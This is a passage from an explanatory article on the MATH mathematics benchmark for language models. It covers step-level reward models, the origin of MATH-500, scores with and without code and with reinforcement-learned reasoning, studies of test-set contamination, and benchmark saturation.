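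The reward model was another fine-tuned GPT-4. To train it, human labellers read 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 labels. A reward model learns little from obvious errors, so the team favoured solutions with wrong final answers that the current reward model rated highly.

The trained reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A single doubtful step can therefore lower the score sharply. A solution with five steps at 98% each scores 0.90, while one with four steps at 99% and one at 30% scores 0.29.

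The team compared this with majority voting and with an outcome reward model trained only on whether each solution's final answer is right. They also tested all three methods on questions from recent AMC contests, with 100 solutions per question.

| How the system chose an answer | MATH (500 problems) | Recent AMC 10 and 12 (84 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 69.6% | 32.8% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 49.1% |
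| Reward model trained on steps | 78.2% | 53.2% |

A reward model can select the correct answer even when a more common wrong answer wins the vote. In the earlier example of the car's average speed, a reward model that detects the faulty averaging step can pick one of the less common solutions that reach 48 km/h.

Still, the reward model trained on step labels accounts for only 8.6 of the 35.7 points between 42.5% and 78.2%, since majority voting with the same solutions already gave 69.6%. The rest came from some mixture of the extra mathematical training, the voting and differences in test conditions.

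### The origin of MATH-500

The 12,000 labelled problems include 4,500 from MATH's test set. As the project grew, the team began collecting labels on several solutions to the same training problem, and they worried that the reward model would overfit to the 7,500 training problems. They therefore moved the 4,500 test problems into the training data and kept the other 500, chosen at random, as a test set, which became MATH-500.

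A random sample gives an unbiased but less precise estimate of the score on the full test set. At a score of 78.2%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.6 points either way with 500 problems, compared with 1.1 points with 5,000. The reward model's 8.6-point lead over voting is 43 problems, which is more than chance would explain. Its 5.8-point lead over the outcome model is 29 problems, only slightly more than the margin of error for the difference between two independent scores, although testing both on the same problems makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

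OpenAI also released the step labels. They cover 90% of the original test set, so a model trained on them can be fairly tested only on the remaining 500 problems.

### GPT-4 with code

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI offered a version of GPT-4 called Code Interpreter, which could write Python programs, run them and read the output. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* that it scored 69.7% on MATH with a zero-shot prompt and one attempt.

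They compared this with 42.2% for GPT-4 without code, almost the same as the 42.5% credited to Microsoft. Their table gives subject scores for the other systems but not for this baseline, so they probably took it from an earlier publication. A better baseline is the 50.4% that GPT-4 got with worked examples in the prompt, which reduces the gain from code from 27 points to about 19. The gain was larger in number theory, from 49.6% to 77.2%, than in geometry, from 36.5% to 53.4%.

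Zhou and colleagues then asked the model to verify its answer with more code and to try again if the check failed, which raised the score to 73.5%. Asking it to verify in words instead gave 69.3%, slightly worse than not asking at all. The score reached 84.3% with a vote over 16 solutions that gave more weight to answers that had passed the check. None of these scores is directly comparable with Minerva's, because Minerva could not run code.

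### Scores with one attempt

OpenAI's *simple-evals* repository has the most consistent series of later scores. The most recent scores in the table below come from *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard by Vals AI, a company that tests models. All the scores are for one attempt per problem without code.

| Model | Released | Tester | Test set | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (preview) | November 2023 | OpenAI | MATH | zero-shot | 64.3% |
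| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | OpenAI | MATH | zero-shot | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI | MATH | zero-shot | 76.6% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | OpenAI | MATH-500 | zero-shot | 85.5% |
| o1 | December 2024 | OpenAI | MATH-500 | zero-shot | 96.4% |
| GPT-4.5 (preview) | February 2025 | OpenAI | MATH-500 | zero-shot | 87.1% |
| o3, high effort | April 2025 | OpenAI | MATH-500 | zero-shot | 98.1% |
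| o4-mini, high effort | April 2025 | OpenAI | MATH-500 | zero-shot | 98.2% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Vals AI | 500 problems | one example | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Vals AI | 500 problems | one example | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Vals AI | 500 problems | one example | 96.4% |

OpenAI switched to MATH-500 with o1-preview. The switch probably made little difference, since the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 75.9% in OpenAI's series before the switch and 75.2% on Vals AI's 500 problems.

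Scores for the newer models depend more on who ran the test. OpenAI reports 96.4% for o1, while Vals AI reports 90.4%. For o3 at its default setting, OpenAI reports 97.8% and Vals AI 94.6%. The two testers used different prompts, and other settings may have differed too. GPT-5's 96.0% comes from Vals AI, so the o3 score to compare it with is Vals AI's 94.6%, which is 1.4 points lower.

The remaining errors can be as basic as a mistake in addition. Vals AI shows a model's attempt to calculate 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. The model correctly rewrote this as 3 plus the squares of three cotangents, and computed the squares as about 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. These add up to about 9, but the model wrote 8 and answered 11 instead of 12.

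### Training models to reason for longer

The largest change between GPT-4o and o1 was in training. According to OpenAI's o1 announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company used large-scale reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to teach the model to make better use of the long chain of thought it writes before answering.

OpenAI did not publish the algorithm. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, describe a public method of this kind, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model:

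1. The model writes a group of solutions to a problem whose answer is known.
2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not.
3. Training makes the solutions that beat the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

In the usual version, the strength of the push is a solution's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

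This method needs problems with answers that a program can check, like those in MATH, but no human labels for individual steps. The reward doesn't specify how to reason, but training makes the model check results or start again more often if doing so leads to more correct answers.

The resulting solutions are much longer. Minerva could write at most 512 tokens. On one problem, Vals AI found that o3-mini used about 2,700 tokens and DeepSeek's R1 wrote more than twice as many characters as o3-mini. Such a model can try several approaches in a single attempt, so one attempt may use as much computation as a vote over several short solutions.

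Vals AI's results for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning, give a cleaner measure of its effect. The model scored 91.6% with extended reasoning and 76.8% without. OpenAI's models also improve when set to reason for longer, although there is little room left for improvement. o3-mini scored 95.8% at low effort and 97.9% at high effort.

Long reasoning explains only part of the rise. GPT-4.5, which doesn't use it, scored 87.1%, almost 23 points above the first GPT-4 Turbo. Better training data and larger models probably account for some of that gain, and contamination might too.

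### How much of the rise is contamination

OpenAI itself raised the possibility of contamination in 2023. *Let's Verify Step by Step* describes an attempt to remove MATH problems from the extra training text by searching for matching strings, a method that misses reworded problems. OpenAI's researchers saw no clear signs of memorisation in the solutions they read, and concluded that contamination might have slightly raised their scores.

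One check for memorisation used recent AMC questions, which were newer than GPT-4's training data. Majority voting scored 32.8% on them, less than half its score on MATH. But MATH also contains many easier problems, so this gap doesn't by itself measure memorisation.

A better check is to alter the MATH problems. Srivastava and colleagues did this in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) by turning problems into templates, so that a program could change the numbers and recompute the answers. Scores were 58% to 80% lower on the altered problems than on the originals. With a 58% drop, a model that solved half of the original problems would solve about a fifth of the altered ones. The researchers expected better prompts to narrow the gap.

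Later models did much better on a similar test. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues had 12 doctoral students rewrite 279 level 5 problems in two ways. The simple version can be solved by the same method as the original but has a different answer. The hard version looks almost the same as the original, but the original method no longer works. Models had one attempt, with a zero-shot prompt and no code.

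| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

o1-mini's score rose slightly on the simple versions, whereas it should have dropped if the model had relied on memorised answers. GPT-4o's score fell by five points, or 14 problems. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, is an example of heavy memorisation. It solved 32% of the originals from MATH's training set but only 5% of those from the test set.

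The drop on the hard versions is more difficult to interpret because Huang and colleagues designed them to require more advanced mathematics. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that those three are in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the first and third must each sit next to the second. Of the 720 ordered choices, 20 work, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

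The researchers read 20 of o1-mini's errors on hard versions of problems it could solve in an easier form. They attributed 40% of these errors to this habit of applying a familiar method where it doesn't fit. If that rate holds generally, the habit would explain about 6 of the 16 points o1-mini lost, though 20 errors are too few for a firm estimate.

Wu and colleagues looked for memorisation more directly. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and checked whether the models could write the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed 54.6% of the questions this way and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly.

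In one case, the researchers gave the models only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". A Qwen model continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", an ending nobody could guess from the opening, and gave the correct answer, 7. On LiveMathBench, a test newer than the Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions from their openings.

This kind of contamination can also mislead research on training methods. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when it was trained by reinforcement learning with random rewards, while Llama did not. When the researchers repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. They concluded that the random rewards had mostly helped Qwen recall what it had memorised.

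Other small models may be affected too. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores on MATH of 26% to 71% for four of them, compared with about 15% for the older Pythia-1.4B. Llama-3.2-3B scored 51%, more than Qwen3-4B's 46%, even though Wu and colleagues had found little memorisation in a slightly older Llama. The result evidently depends on the model version and the detection method.

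The evidence suggests that contamination explains only a few points of the leading models' scores. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and the o1 models lost at most five points on the simple versions, while OpenAI's scores rose by more than 30 points between GPT-4 Turbo and o1. That estimate covers only memorised answers. Results on the hard versions suggest that the models also did well partly because they had trained on many similar problems.

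### Saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near the highest level reached and too close to tell apart. On MATH-500, the top five models in the paper's data are o3 at 99.2%, Grok 4 at 99.0%, DeepSeek R1 at 98.3%, and GLM-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 at 98.2%. The difference between the highest and lowest of these scores is five problems out of 500.

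Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by its standard error. A value near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. MATH-500 gets 0.92, in the highest of their five categories. The value is this high because they compute the standard error from the square root of the number of problems, which is unusual and makes 500 problems count as about 22. With all 500, the index would be about 0.14, which they would class as low. The ordinary significance test still supports their conclusion, since a gap of one point is within the 95% margin of 1.4 points.

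Differences between testers are an even larger obstacle. o3 scores 99.2% in this study, 97.8% in *simple-evals* and 94.6% on Vals AI's leaderboard. That 4.6-point range is more than four times the gap between the top five models.

Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 29 had high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer problems tended to be more saturated, while keeping the test problems private made no clear difference. So the move from 5,000 problems to 500 probably shortened MATH's useful life. With 5,000 problems, the margin of error on the same one-point gap would be about 0.4 points, and the test could still separate first place from fifth. Vals AI has stopped running its version on new models because scores have saturated.

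Harder tests have replaced MATH, but models have already reached the top score on one. In July 2026, models from two Chinese companies each scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad questions, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, first place and fifth were 11.4 points apart when Akhtar and colleagues collected their data, so the test could still be used to distinguish the best models.
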